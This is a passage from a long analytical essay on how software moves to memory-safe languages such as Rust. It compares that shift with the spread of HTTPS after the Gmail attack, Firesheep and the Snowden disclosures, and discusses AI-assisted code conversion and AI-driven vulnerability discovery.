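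These rules also reject some programs that would have worked, and low-level software sometimes has to break them to talk to hardware or call a library written in C, for instance. Programmers can do this in unsafe blocks, which are sections of code marked with the word `unsafe`. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* lists five additional operations that the compiler permits there without checking. The most important are following a raw pointer (a bare memory address with no ownership attached) and calling functions marked unsafe. The compiler still applies its ordinary checks to everything else. Programmers usually put an unsafe block inside a function that other code can call safely, so a reviewer who suspects a memory error has only a small part of the program to read. About 4% of the Rust code in Android is in unsafe blocks.

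### Why the total falls without a rewrite

Google's Android team began to move new development to memory-safe languages around 2019 and left most of the existing C and C++ where it was. Google (2024) explains why this can work. Vulnerabilities in a given piece of code become rarer as it ages, because people find and fix them. If a vulnerability survives for $\lambda$ years on average, the share still present after $t$ years is

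$$e^{-t/\lambda}$$

Google's simulation of a growing codebase used an average vulnerability lifetime of 2.5 years, which would mean five-year-old code has 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. A 2022 academic study of open-source projects found longer lifetimes, which give a factor of 3.4.

Suppose a company has ten million lines of C++, written at a steady rate of one million lines a year, and each new million adds 100 memory-safety vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, 67% of those present in one year are still there the next, and the codebase contains about 300. The company now writes a growing share of its new code in Rust, which we assume for simplicity adds no such vulnerabilities, and changes the old code only to fix bugs.

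| Year | Left from the year before | Added by new C++ | Total | C++ in use (million lines) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 300 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 201 | 80 | 281 | 10.8 |
| 2 | 188 | 60 | 248 | 11.4 |
| 3 | 167 | 40 | 207 | 11.8 |
| 4 | 138 | 20 | 158 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 106 | 20 | 126 | 12.2 |
| 6 | 85 | 20 | 105 | 12.4 |

After six years, the company has 24% more C++ than at the start but 65% fewer vulnerabilities. Rewriting the oldest code would have achieved much less, because at the start the oldest two million lines contain about seven of the 300 vulnerabilities, while the newest two million contain about 167.

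The weak point is that researchers can only measure the lifetimes of known vulnerabilities. Old code may seem to have few flaws partly because nobody has examined it lately, and AI tools have recently found many in old C code. Finding flaws faster would shorten their lifetimes and help the strategy in the long run, if the code's owners can fix them.

Android's figures follow the predicted curve. ThreatDown gives 223 memory-safety vulnerabilities for 2019 and 85 for 2022, and Google projected 36 for all of 2024. Their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024, and Vander Stoep reports less than 20% for 2025. An increase in other vulnerabilities would also lower this share, but if the counts and percentages cover the same vulnerabilities, the others rose only from about 70 to about 114, far too little to explain the drop. However, Google was also improving its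 C and C++ in other ways during those years, and thinks this may be why the results were better than its simulation predicted.

### Fewer changes to undo

Vander Stoep's more surprising figures are about productivity. By 2025, Android's developers at Google were adding slightly more net lines of Rust than of C++, so he had many changes in both languages to compare. He used only changes by Google's platform developers, many of whom write both languages, grouped them into four sizes, and tracked them from 2023 to 2025. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers rolled back medium and large Rust changes (undid them after merging) about a quarter as often as C++ changes of those sizes.

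This is an observational comparison, and matching changes by size leaves many other differences uncontrolled. C++ changes may more often touch old components that much else depends on, where a change in any language is more likely to break something. Developers who took up Rust early may also be more careful than average. The reduction in review time is concentrated in the largest changes and is roughly zero for some of the others. Vander Stoep suspects that the reduction grew between 2023 and 2024 because the team had become more experienced. If so, teams new to Rust should expect a smaller one. The difference in rollbacks is harder to explain away, since it appears at every size and in all three years.

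If even half of the difference is due to the language, the company that pays for switching to Rust also gets the savings, because it is the one that has to repeat reviews and sometimes investigate when a change is rolled back. HTTPS never offered a small shop this advantage, since the shop's certificate mainly protects its customers.

These savings can't be why Android started using Rust. Vander Stoep writes that Google adopted it for security and calls the effect on delivery "the biggest surprise". But Google also attributes the 2019 decision to the growing cost and complexity of dealing with memory-safety vulnerabilities.

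### One near-miss in five million lines

Vander Stoep also claims that Rust has reduced the density of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android more than a thousandfold. Google had found one potential vulnerability in Android's roughly five million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million, which is about 5,000 times as high. The Rust bug was a buffer overflow in an image decoder called CrabbyAVIF, and Google fixed it before any public release. Android's memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit anyway, because it places guard pages around large blocks of memory so that an overflow crashes the program.

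This ratio rests on a single vulnerability, but it would still be large if the true average were several times higher. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, a count of one is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true average of up to 5.6. That would be 1.1 per million lines, about 1/900 of the C and C++ figure.

The code's age calls for another correction. People have had decades to find the flaws in Android's C and C++, and much less time to look at the Rust. Suppose that the Rust is one year old on average and that vulnerabilities in it come to light at the rate in the table above. A third of them would have appeared so far, so the true number would be three times higher. Combining this with the upper limit of 5.6 gives

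$$\frac{5.6 \times 3}{5} \approx 3.4 \text{ per million lines}$$

or about 300 times fewer than in C and C++.

The figure of 1,000 is a bigger problem. Vander Stoep doesn't explain how Google arrived at it, and nobody outside the company can check the calculation. At that density, the 223 vulnerabilities of 2019 would have come from fewer than 250,000 lines of code, so the figure presumably covers many years of vulnerabilities, and perhaps many flaws that developers caught before release. If so, a fair comparison would need an equally thorough count for Rust. A better baseline would be new C++ code written by the same team with the same modern tools, since such code is probably safer than the historical average. Google also chose the measure, collected the data and published the result, after promoting Rust for years and granting $1 million to the Rust Foundation, which supports the language.

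Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, warns against comparing the languages by their counts in public vulnerability databases, because the two communities treat potential memory errors differently. If a Rust library lets safe code cause a memory error, its maintainers generally treat this as a vulnerability in the library, even if no real program triggers the error. Nearly every C library would count as vulnerable by that standard, but in C people blame the program that called the library incorrectly.

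The data are more convincing on a narrower point, that unsafe blocks do not cancel the benefit. Four per cent of Android's five million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines, are unsafe. If they had vulnerabilities at Google's rate for C++, there would have been about 200, and Google knew of one. Even if the C++ rate is ten times too high, the expected number is 20.

### What AI conversion costs, and how people check it

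Writing new code in Rust leaves the old C in place, and some of it handles data sent by attackers. Google engineers Bastian Kersting and Max Hils used the company's Gemini model to convert one such library, giflib, which decodes GIF images, to Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the project as a way to deal with such dependencies. According to 何 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*, Gemini translated about 3,000 lines of C, and people then had to correct its handling of pointers and lifetimes, especially where Rust and C code call each other.

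The checking must have taken far more computation than the translation. The team decoded more than 30 million real GIF files with both versions and required the outputs to match bit for bit. They then spent six days fuzzing, which means running a program on automatically generated inputs, and completed 200 million runs. This turned up two errors in the original C, including a write outside the allowed memory. Outside researchers later reported the memory error independently, but by then Google was running the Rust version. Debian's *CVE-2026-26740* still lists the C library as vulnerable in three releases of the operating system.

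The new version was about as fast as the old one. It also let Google stop decoding images in a sandbox, a sealed-off process that limits the damage from an attack, and this shortened the slowest responses. The conversion therefore eliminated the expense of running the sandbox, as well as a class of flaws.

Sumner's port of Bun was more than a hundred times larger. He did it in 11 days in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude, Anthropic's model, and described it in July. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs him, so he had reasons to want the port to succeed. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should look in Rust, then had it propose an owner and a lifetime for every field in Bun's data structures. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. Within about two minutes, the copies of Claude were interfering with each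 other's work, so he barred them from using most version-control commands. The work then went too slowly, so he divided it among 64 copies in four working folders. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, the translation took about two days and produced code that didn't compile, and fixing about 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours.

Root.cz's *JavaScriptový runtime Bun byl přepsán ze Zigu do Rustu za 11 dní* puts the cost of rewriting Bun in Rust at $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of Zig. A manual rewrite by four engineers, each paid $250,000 for a year's work, would have cost $1 million. Sumner says he had ruled that out anyway because it would have meant a year without fixes and features, and he had planned to enforce stricter coding habits in Zig instead. He wanted memory safety, couldn't afford it, and adopted it within weeks of the price falling, which makes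 this a clear example of the cost explanation.

Bun's existing test suite, which had a million assertions, was written in TypeScript, so it could test either version. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change, not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case, the translated code passed a block of memory to a C library to close later, but Rust automatically freed the block at the end of that section of code. The library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The code had compiled without errors because Rust's rules don't cover what a C library does with a pointer.

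Sumner checked the output of these loops for problems and changed the instructions when he found any, but nobody read a million lines of new code. Liu (2026) objects that the AI translated one function at a time, while some of a program's constraints span many functions and are known only to the original author. A broken constraint might pass today's tests and cause a failure only when the program is under heavy load. Two months later, Willison (2026) found signs of the Rust version inside Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming tool, so the program's common paths have had a great deal of real use, though its rare ones may not have.

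The port also lacks some of Rust's protection. Sumner deliberately kept the structure of the Zig code, and a commenter counted 10,428 lines that open an unsafe block, in 736 of about 1,440 files, according to a user who copied the count from another site into the FreeBSD forum thread *AI and Rust triggers*. Sumner plans to reduce these gradually. Ladybird, a new browser project, got a similar result when it used AI to convert part of its JavaScript engine from C++ into about 25,000 lines of Rust. Its developers described the result as C++ in Rust form, according to Root.cz's *Prohlížeč Ladybird plánuje přejít z C++ na Rust, práce urychlují AI systémy*. Such code works, but people still have to rewrite parts of it before the compiler can check them properly.

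DARPA, the US military's research agency, wants to automate the whole job through its TRACTOR programme, short for "Translating All C to Rust". *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's contribution, which covers both generating the Rust with a model and testing at scale that it is equivalent to the C. The testing is at least as hard as the translation. Runtime Verification, a company that converted a piece of the Linux kernel, warns that "a rewrite that is safe but wrong is useless", and compares the two versions by feeding them the same generated inputs. Such tests cover only the inputs tried. Also, where the C has a memory error, a correct translation has to behave differently, so a person must decide which differences are mistakes.

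AI also makes new Rust cheaper to write, since programmers no longer have to master the ownership rules first. *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)* (nikomatsakis, 2026) quotes a report that Meta's engineers had written twice as much Rust so far that year as in the previous nine years combined. TypeScript grew even faster there, so part of the increase comes from AI producing more code of every kind.

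### Old devices and the code underneath

Conversion is cheapest where good tests exist, and old C code often has few. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, thinks that Rust would eliminate about 60% of the kernel's bugs, but he doesn't want people to rewrite existing parts unless they maintain them. SoylentNews reports that he also mentioned one of the kernel's first Rust components, which displays a QR code after a crash. The component received a buffer and its size but never checked the size, so it could write all over memory.

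Embedded systems, the computers inside products such as industrial equipment and medical devices, are harder still. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that the security company Forescout used AI models to examine ten widely used pieces of networking software. Forescout confirmed 99 vulnerabilities, 66 of them new, for at most $2,300 in model costs and about 90 hours of work. Some of the affected products no longer have a vendor to issue a fix. Even a free and perfect translation into Rust would not help those products, because nobody would install it. Even for new devices, Rebert notes in *Memory Safety at Scale* (2026) that low-level code has to deal with hardware that no language's rules can control.

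Safe languages also run on top of code that isn't safe. In November 2026 the research firm Calif disclosed Java4Shell, a vulnerability in Java's own runtime. According to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), Java on some processors replaces a common decoding routine with hand-tuned machine code that writes 64 bytes at a time. A malformed input makes the calculated length fall below zero, and the routine writes all 64 bytes where at most two belong. Java then correctly rejects the input, but 62 bytes beyond the buffer have already changed. Calif used this flaw, which a Java programmer could have done nothing to prevent, to run its own code on a server.

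Rust's equivalent is its standard library, which provides almost every Rust program with lists, text handling and other basics. In 2024 it contained about 7,500 unsafe functions, and people had reported 57 soundness problems in three years, according to Slashdot's *Verify the Rust's Standard Library's 7,500 Unsafe Functions*. A soundness problem lets safe code break memory safety. Amazon and the Rust Foundation offered rewards for mathematical proofs that these functions are correct. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that the effort had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities and describes this as mildly encouraging.

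Microsoft's FORGE Lab then used an AI-powered scanner and found several memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard library. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, traces them to three mistaken assumptions in unsafe code. The first is that other code will not panic, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error. If a routine panics after moving a value out of a list but before recording the move, the clean-up code can free the value twice. The second is that functions supplied by the user, such as one that reports how many items are coming, work correctly. The third is that the operating system behaves as documented. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger the bug.

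The compiler has flaws too. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a bug, reported in October 2026, that lets the compiler accept certain safe Rust programs that read freed memory. The bug was 11 years old, although the Rust project says that exploiting it requires deliberately malicious code. Even with these flaws, Rust is far safer than C, where any line that handles a pointer may contain such an error. The unsafe parts of Rust's library are few enough for a laboratory or a proof contest to examine, and a single correction protects every program that developers rebuild with the new version.

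## The case for shocks: surveillance disclosures and decades of memory errors

Gmail, Facebook and Yahoo encrypted their pages between 2010 and early 2014, as a series of events made plain HTTP look more dangerous: an attack on Google, the release of a free tool that let people take over strangers' accounts in a café, and Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. Certificate prices can't explain the timing, because all three companies could have afforded HTTPS years earlier. They already had HTTPS working for logins or as an option, so they could switch everyone over fairly quickly once they were alarmed. Memory errors caused at least as much alarm from 1988 onwards, but for most of that time there was no practical replacement for C in an operating system or a browser. After each shock over memory errors, companies patched their software, tested it more and added defences,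 but kept writing C and C++.

### Gmail and the attack on Google

In mid-December 2009, Google found that intruders had broken into its corporate network and stolen some of its intellectual property. On 12 January 2010, it disclosed the attack and said that it had come from China, had hit at least twenty other large companies, and seemed to be aimed at accessing the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. On the same day, Google announced that Gmail would use HTTPS by default. Gmail had offered permanent HTTPS since 2008, but users had to find the setting and turn it on.

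The two announcements were very likely related, but Google also wrote that it had spent the previous few months weighing the extra security against the delay that HTTPS adds. Several dozen security researchers had asked for this change in an open letter in June 2009, and Google had replied that it was considering a trial. Giving the attack all the credit would therefore go too far, since it may only have brought the switch forward by some months.

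HTTPS would not have kept the intruders out, because they got in through a use-after-free flaw, a type of memory error, in Internet Explorer. A memory error may therefore have helped bring about the best-known early switch to web encryption. A browser written in a memory-safe language would have been a more relevant remedy, but nobody had a competitive one in 2010, whereas HTTPS needed only a change of default.

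### Firesheep

Eric Butler, a programmer from Seattle, released Firesheep at a conference in San Diego in October 2010. Security engineers had known for years that many sites encrypted the login page but then sent the session cookie unencrypted. Firesheep used this flaw to list people on the same wifi network in a Firefox panel, often with their names and photographs. More than 100,000 people downloaded it in about a day. Butler said he wanted to force the sites to protect their users.

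Large sites generally responded by offering HTTPS as an option, and changed the default later:

| Site | HTTPS throughout, as an option | HTTPS by default |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail | July 2008 | January 2010 |
| Facebook | January 2011 | November 2012 to July 2013, by region |
| Twitter | March 2011 | February 2012 |
| Yahoo Mail | around the start of 2013 | January 2014 |
| Wikipedia | October 2011 | August 2013 for most logged-in users, June 2015 for everyone |

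Facebook introduced its HTTPS option three months after Firesheep, but Firesheep may not have been the cause. Earlier in January 2011, someone was inserting code into Facebook's login page as it travelled to users in Tunisia, to collect their passwords. Facebook responded by moving Tunisian logins to HTTPS. It then took two more years to make HTTPS the default, partly because outside companies supplied the games and other applications on its pages, and they had to support HTTPS too.

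Firesheep's method worked just as well against a small shop or a discussion forum. If fear had been enough, small sites should have switched to HTTPS in 2011 too. In Helme's August 2015 count of the top million sites, almost five years after Butler released Firesheep, under 7% of those that responded redirected visitors to HTTPS. Owners of small sites would still have had to buy and install certificates, and many had probably never heard of Firesheep.

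### What Snowden's documents added

The Guardian published the first story from Snowden's documents on 6 June 2013. He had worked as a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. The documents described secret court orders and agreements with companies, and the tapping of communications lines. Ten years later, four people who had dealt with the consequences wrote separate essays for Farrell, Badii and colleagues, in *Reflections on Ten Years Past the Snowden Revelations*, published in 2023 as RFC 9446. (RFCs are the numbered documents in which internet engineers publish standards and other technical texts.)

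One of the four, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier, helped journalists interpret the documents. He recalled that security experts had long assumed the NSA was doing such things but had "never really sat down and figured out the details". Another, the computer science professor Steven Bellovin, gives an example of how much confirmation can matter. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that whoever had chosen the constants in an official random number generator might be able to predict its output, which would help them break encryption that relied on it. Cryptographers were very suspicious, and Bellovin assigned the subject to his students, but it got little further attention for six years. Then Snowden's documents showed that the NSA had tampered with a major cryptographic standard, although the published reports didn't name the standard.

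Yahoo is the best evidence that the disclosures led a particular company to act. In October 2013, the Washington Post reported that on a single day in 2012 the NSA had collected about 445,000 email address books from Yahoo and 34,000 from Gmail. The two services had roughly the same number of users, but Gmail had used HTTPS by default since 2010 and Yahoo had not. On the day of the report, Yahoo said it would encrypt all its mail connections by default from January, and it did so about twelve weeks later. It had offered encryption as an option for about a year by then, so most of the engineering was presumably complete.

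A leaked slide about XKeyscore, an NSA tool for searching intercepted traffic, included Wikipedia among its examples. On 1 August 2013 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, wrote that the leak had led members of its community to push for HTTPS by default, although the foundation was already planning the change. It switched most logged-in users within the month. Its servers could not yet handle encrypted connections for all readers, who had to wait until June 2015. Yahoo and Wikimedia were reacting to similar news, and Wikimedia seems to have taken a year and a half longer mostly because it was less ready.

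Other documents showed that the NSA and its British counterpart had been copying data from the private links between companies' data centres. Slashdot's *10 Years After Snowden's First Leak, What Have We Learned?* quotes Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, as saying the government was "finding the few points in their global networks where data passed unencrypted". HTTPS doesn't protect those links, because it ends at the company's outer servers. Google, which had already begun encrypting its links, sped up the work, and Yahoo promised to encrypt its own by the spring of 2014. Wizner thinks the disclosures' largest effect was to make big technology companies less cooperative with the government. He isn't a neutral source, but companies with foreign customers did have a commercial reason to show they were resisting.

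### RFC 7258 and ten years of hindsight

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), whose volunteers write most of the internet's technical standards, took up the subject within weeks. Participants discussed it informally in Berlin in July 2013, opened a mailing list in August, and held a crowded session on "hardening the Internet" in November. A workshop in London early the next year drew 150 engineers and had a waiting list. In May 2014 the IETF published *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258; Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014).

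The RFC defines pervasive monitoring as widespread and often covert surveillance through the intrusive collection of content or of metadata, such as the headers that show where a message is going. It differs from an ordinary wiretap because it is indiscriminate and very large in scale. "Attack" is a technical term here and implies nothing about motives. A government, an advertising company and a criminal can all use the same methods, so engineers can't design a protocol that stops the criminal and lets the government through.

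Farrell and Tschofenig require only that anyone who develops an IETF specification be able to say whether pervasive monitoring is relevant to it, how they have taken it into account, and why they made the related design decisions. Documents don't each need a new section on it. The aim is to make monitoring much more expensive or easier to detect, not to make it impossible. Suppose an agency taps a cable that carries a million people's traffic. If the traffic is plain text, reading one more person's messages costs almost nothing. If it is encrypted, the agency may have to break into that person's phone or the company's servers, and then do it again for the next person.

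Even this was hard to agree on. In *Pervasive Monitoring is an Attack*, Bray (2014) called the path to consensus "particularly rough" and the resistance "vociferous". Stephen Farrell, who wrote the RFC with Hannes Tschofenig, recalls more than 1,000 emails in the final round of comments. He writes that most participants agreed with the message, but some objected to making it part of the IETF's formal process.

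The larger weakness is that the IETF writes specifications but, as the RFC acknowledges, doesn't control whether anyone uses them. HTTPS had already been available for nearly twenty years when the disclosures came. Bellovin writes, "The standards have long existed; what was missing was adoption." In his account, fear after the disclosures led people to deploy more encryption, and Let's Encrypt helped by removing the difficulty and expense of certificates.

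Farrell lists many results. Most email between mail servers travelled in plain text in 2013, and more than 90% is now encrypted. The IETF developed encryption for DNS, where engineers had hardly considered privacy before. It also produced a new version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. Farrell says this work began mainly because of attacks on older versions, but he regards the decision to encrypt more of the opening exchange as a fairly direct result of the disclosures. Some projects failed, including a plan to encrypt traffic at a lower level of the network, which collapsed because few people were interested and companies already had another method.

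Farzaneh Badii, a researcher on internet governance, is more cautious. She writes that the effect on human rights is very difficult to measure, and that one can't attribute all the new protocols to Snowden. She argues more narrowly that the disclosures sped things up, because engineers who had thought mass surveillance was too expensive to be practical could no longer think so. Before 2013, she says, a proposal to encrypt DNS queries would have drawn objections that it was costly or unnecessary.

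All four were participants, and Farrell was describing the effects of his own document, so they may overrate what the community achieved. But Farrell also thinks the annoyance has faded somewhat over the years, and says engineers never felt it nearly as strongly about the legal collection of personal data by the companies that employ them.

### Did encrypted traffic jump after June 2013?

The most quoted figures at the time came from Sandvine, a company that sells internet providers equipment for classifying and managing the traffic on their networks. Sandvine found that between early 2013 and early 2014, the encrypted share of peak-hour traffic rose from 2.3% to 3.8% in North America and from 1.5% to 6.1% in Europe.

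These percentages are small because they count bytes, and video makes up most of the traffic at peak hours. They also cover a year in which several things happened. For instance, Facebook finished changing its default, a project it had started well before Snowden's disclosures. Comparing two points a year apart can't separate such a change from a reaction to the news.

The household data from Naylor and colleagues are better, because they start well before the disclosures. But the jump caused by Facebook's switch came two months before the first story, and YouTube's change came seven months after it. Felt and colleagues also cite repeated scans of the million most popular sites, in which the number presenting a certificate grew by 23% between 2012 and 2013. That growth must have started before the disclosures could have had much effect.

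Browser data can't settle whether the surveillance disclosures sped up the move to HTTPS, because the data in Felt and colleagues begin after the disclosures, in July 2014 for Chrome and July 2015 for Firefox. Both series rise fairly steadily from there. The researchers, who worked at Google, Mozilla and Cisco, write that many large sites moved to HTTPS in response to efforts that arose after tampering and surveillance came to public attention. They were well placed to know, but their account is testimony rather than a measurement.

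The only evidence that the disclosures raised the encrypted share of web traffic as a whole is timing, and the timing doesn't fit very well. The case rests on what particular companies, especially Yahoo, said and did. It's weaker for the millions of small sites that adopted HTTPS after 2015. Let's Encrypt made their adoption possible, and its founders had incorporated their nonprofit in May 2013, a few weeks before The Guardian's first story.

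### From the Morris worm to the Windows worms

In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. It disabled thousands of machines. The usual estimate of 6,000, about a tenth of the internet at the time, was little more than a guess. The worm spread in several ways, including through weak passwords and a buffer overflow in a program that answered queries about a computer's users. That program read its input with a standard C routine called `gets`, which cannot check whether the input fits in the space available.

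Administrators replaced the faulty program within days. DARPA paid for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University to coordinate responses to future incidents, and many countries later set up similar ones. But the C language barely changed. The first official C standard, issued in 1989, a year after the worm, included `gets`, and the function stayed in the standard until 2011.

Much larger worms hit Microsoft's software between 2001 and 2003. Code Red infected about 359,000 web servers in less than 14 hours in July 2001. In January 2003, Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet in about ten minutes. Blaster spread through ordinary Windows computers that August. All three exploited buffer overflows that Microsoft had already patched, six months earlier in Slammer's case, but many owners hadn't installed the patches.

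In January 2002 Bill Gates told Microsoft's employees to put security ahead of new features. The company then stopped work on Windows for weeks while thousands of developers took security training and reviewed the code. It also began publishing patches on a fixed day each month, turned on the Windows firewall by default, and had its compiler add a check for overflows.

To add the check to the program that stored a ten-byte name in bytes 100 to 109, the compiler puts a random value in bytes 110 to 117 and moves the return address up to 118. A twenty-byte name still reaches the return address, but it overwrites the random value on the way. Before the program returns, it compares that value with a saved copy and stops if they differ. The check adds little running time, and existing C code only needs to be recompiled to use it. However, it doesn't help against a use after free, or against an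 overflow that stops short of the random value and damages only other data.

After the worms, Microsoft had the motive and the money to change languages. It also had a memory-safe language, C#, which has a garbage collector and was released in 2002. The next year its researchers started Singularity, an experimental operating system written mostly in a variant of C#, but it never became a product. Windows contained tens of millions of lines of C and C++, and its customers expected their existing programs and devices to keep working.

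### Heartbleed

In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL, a free C library that encrypted the connections of a large share of HTTPS sites. A missing length check let attackers read up to 64 kilobytes of the server memory next to a message, which could include passwords or the site's private key. The name Heartbleed, a logo and extensive news coverage made it probably the most widely known software bug up to that time. About half a million sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. For a few days, sites that had adopted encryption were worse off in this respect than sites on plain HTTP, which the flaw did not affect.

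Most large sites installed the corrected version quickly, but a site whose key might have leaked also needed a new key and a new certificate. Scans found that only about a tenth of the vulnerable sites had replaced their certificates within a month, and that one in seven of those had kept the old key, which made the replacement pointless.

Heartbleed also led companies to fund open-source security. OpenSSL's developers had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations for software that much of the world's commerce depended on. Within three weeks of the bug's disclosure, the Linux Foundation had persuaded Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others to pledge several million dollars for OpenSSL and similar projects. In 2016 Google started OSS-Fuzz, a free service that finds such bugs by continuously running open-source programs on generated inputs, and cited Heartbleed as a reason for starting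 it.

Two groups were unhappy enough with OpenSSL to make their own versions. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, deleted tens of thousands of lines of code and called the result LibreSSL. Google made BoringSSL. Although the library's only purpose is security, both groups kept it in C, which is not memory-safe, because it had to be fast, run on nearly every kind of device, and work with the thousands of C programs that already called it. Rust could have met most of those requirements, but its first stable version came out thirteen months after Heartbleed.

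### Seventy per cent

In February 2019, Matt Miller, a security engineer at Microsoft, reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities the company had fixed since 2006 were memory-safety vulnerabilities, and that the share had hardly changed from year to year. In May 2020, the Chrome team published a similar figure for its browser. Of 912 serious security bugs since 2015, about 70% were memory errors, and half of those were use-after-free errors. That is around 640 memory errors in five years, or one every three days, in a program whose developers had more security tools and expertise than almost anyone else.

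The figures show that fifteen years of repairs had not reduced memory errors' share of the problem, but some of the hardening may still have helped. A random value next to the return address makes a flaw harder to exploit without removing it, so the flaw still appears in the count. And if testing removes memory errors and other errors at the same rate, the share stays at 70% while both totals fall.

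No attack took place on either date, so these findings were only mild shocks. Unlike the worms, though, they showed that many separate emergencies had a single cause, and they measured its share. They also came when engineers had an alternative to switch to. Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around the time of Miller's talk, and Chrome, which at first concentrated on making its C++ pointers safer, began allowing Rust in its code in 2023. It's hard to say how much the 70% figure contributed to these changes, since the same engineers were counting the bugs and choosing the languages.

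### Mythos and the kernel's mailbox

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks without human help. The company gave access only to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and others in Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Many were ten or twenty years old, and the oldest, in OpenBSD, was 27.

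By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 major vulnerabilities, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and listed 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities* reports that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were as serious as the model had rated them. If the same rate held for the rest, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be that serious.

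Not all of these are memory errors, and Anthropic's totals don't show how many are. One flaw was in wolfSSL, a C library that encrypts connections for billions of devices. It would have let an attacker forge certificates and impersonate a bank's website. The flaw looks like a mistake in checking signatures, which Rust would not necessarily have prevented.

Repairs have been much slower than discovery. Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's dashboard, which on 22 May listed 1,596 flaws reported to 281 projects and 97 patched. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Nearly 12,000 of the findings and only 15 of the fixes had appeared since September.

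The figure of 217 probably understates what Glasswing achieved. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws that Mythos helped it find in a single version of Firefox, so the ledger evidently leaves out much of what partners repaired in their own products. A project may also fix a flaw without telling anyone. VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, has some interest in showing that a competitor's list is poor. But it also found 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used download tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, found "something fishy" in Anthropic's earlier data and objected that outsiders had to take too much of it on trust.

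Linux maintainers face the same pressure as recipients of bug reports. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux* quotes one of them, Willy Tarreau, as saying that the kernel security list got two or three reports a week two years earlier and five to ten a day by March 2026. That is roughly a twentyfold increase. Tarreau said that most of the reports were sound. But many researchers were running similar tools on the same code and couldn't see one another's reports on the private list, so maintainers spent their time pointing people to existing fixes. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told researchers to send AI-found bugs to the relevant maintainers in public, preferably with a patch.

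The number of catalogued vulnerabilities fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to more than 1,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*. The number rose because AI tools were examining code that people rarely read, not because the code had become three times worse. Many of the flaws were minor and in obscure drivers. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the networking code, wrote that "we are completely overwhelmed" and estimated that between a third and a half of the 648 patches in one cycle were low-priority work prompted by AI.

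Most of the response has again been faster repair. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which makes the Ubuntu version of Linux, moved to a two-week update cycle. OpenAI claimed in November that its security model had found and patched nearly 1,000 kernel issues, though *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) notes that people were already discussing a third of them publicly. That month, Torvalds credited AI-written fixes with most of the progress in the latest kernel. If models can write good patches as fast as they find flaws, the present backlog may be temporary.

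### New code in Rust, old code in C

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who has seen every kernel security bug since 2005, drew a different lesson in May 2026. "You are going to save Linux," he told the audience at Rust Week, a conference in Utrecht. SoylentNews reports that he had just spent "a long month or two" on the kernel's security list, after AI tools had exposed a run of serious holes. By then the kernel team was cataloguing about 13 vulnerabilities a day, or roughly 800 to 900 in the nine or ten weeks each release takes, which fits the rising counts.

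His examples were ordinary mistakes. Someone had failed to check a pointer in Bluetooth code 15 years earlier, and elsewhere a programmer had forgotten to release a lock when an error occurred. A lock keeps two parts of the kernel from changing the same data at once, and if nobody releases it, everything that needs the data waits forever. In C, the programmer has to remember to take the lock before touching the data and to release it on every path out of the function. In the kernel's Rust code, the data is inside the lock, so the compiler rejects any code that tries to reach it without taking the lock first, and the program releases the lock automatically at the end. These protections go beyond strict memory safety, and they are a large part of why he expects Rust to eliminate so many bugs.

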